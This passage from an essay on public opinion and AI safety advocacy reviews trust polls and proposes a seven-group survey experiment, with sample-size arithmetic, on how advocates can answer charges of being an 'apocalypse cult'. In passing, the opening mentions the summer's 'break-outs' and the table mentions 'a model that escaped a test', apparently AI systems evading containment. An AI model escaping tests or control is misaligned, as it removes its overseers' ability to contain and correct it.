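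The summer's break-outs and Coxon's resignation came too late to affect the March polls, but they would make any comparison between March and the autumn harder to interpret. Most people in the August focus groups had not even heard of the Hugging Face incident, so they probably had not heard of a podcast remark about a digital god either.

Polls about trust have the same limits, because someone can distrust OpenAI for seeming greedy or careless without suspecting it of being religious. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of five countries in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on this subject, found that Americans would rather have scientific organizations and regulators decide how advanced AI develops than technology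 companies. The people they trusted for guidance on safety included researchers at universities and non-profits, but one in five trusted nobody.

### An experiment that could isolate the effect

Researchers could test the counter-charge by adapting Chow and Levin's design. All participants would first read a safety advocate's proposal, such as requiring companies to pause training of the most powerful models until outside experts have tested them. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of seven groups.

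| What the group reads next | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How people judge the proposal on its own |
| A critic calls the advocate part of an apocalypse cult | How much damage the cult charge does |
| The cult charge, which the advocate denies | Whether any reply at all repairs the damage |
| The cult charge, which the advocate answers with evidence about a model that escaped a test | What an advocate gives up by not using evidence |
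| The cult charge, and the advocate says the critic's movement is the real religion | Whether the counter-charge does better than a denial or evidence |
| The cult charge, and the advocate makes the same complaint about the critic without religious words | Whether the religious label adds anything |
| No cult charge, but the advocate calls AI's builders a religion | What happens when an advocate accuses first, as Tegmark and Harris did |

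The replies should be equally long and come from the same speaker. Researchers should write several versions of each, so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy line. Some versions of the counter-charge should be about evidence and others about values. Researchers could also vary whether the advocate quotes the critic or somebody else in the critic's camp.

The main outcome should be support for the proposal, since that is what the advocate wants. The proposal has to be a policy that people disagree about. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, so no message could increase support for that by much. Researchers should also ask readers how likely they think a serious AI accident is, whether they trust the advocate and the critic, and how warmly they feel toward each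 side. Giving readers a chance to sign a real petition would test whether they act on their opinions. Asking them what the proposal was would show whether the quarrel had made them forget it, and repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half of one group supports the proposal and researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

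$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}568$$

people. Seven groups come to almost 11,000. That is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue.

Different audiences may react in opposite ways. Religious people might dislike hearing "religion" used as an insult but respond well to a charge of idolatry, as Miller hoped. Party matters too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue in October 2025, although the parties differed over whether scientists look after the public's interests. A counter-charge that won over one party and annoyed the other could do harm even if average support stayed the same. Researchers would need about four times as many people to detect a five-point difference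 in effect between two equal halves of the sample as to detect a five-point effect overall, so they should choose one or two such comparisons in advance.

Legislators and their staff are the hardest audience to recruit and perhaps the most important. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024), Chow and Levin regret that they could not afford to survey political elites. A smaller study, with about 120 legislative staff in each of two groups, could still be worthwhile. Researchers could expect to detect an effect as large as the 18 points that Chow and Levin found among the public, though they would probably miss a five-point effect.
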